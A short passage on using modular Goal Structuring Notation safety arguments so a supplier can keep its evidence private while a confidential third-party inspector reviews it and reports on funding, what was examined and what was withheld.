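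GSN allows authors to divide an argument into modules, so a supplier could show its claims and their conditions while keeping the evidence private. A third party bound to confidentiality could then inspect it. The buyer would rely on the inspector's judgement, so the inspection report should state who paid for the work, which evidence the inspector examined and what the supplier refused to show.
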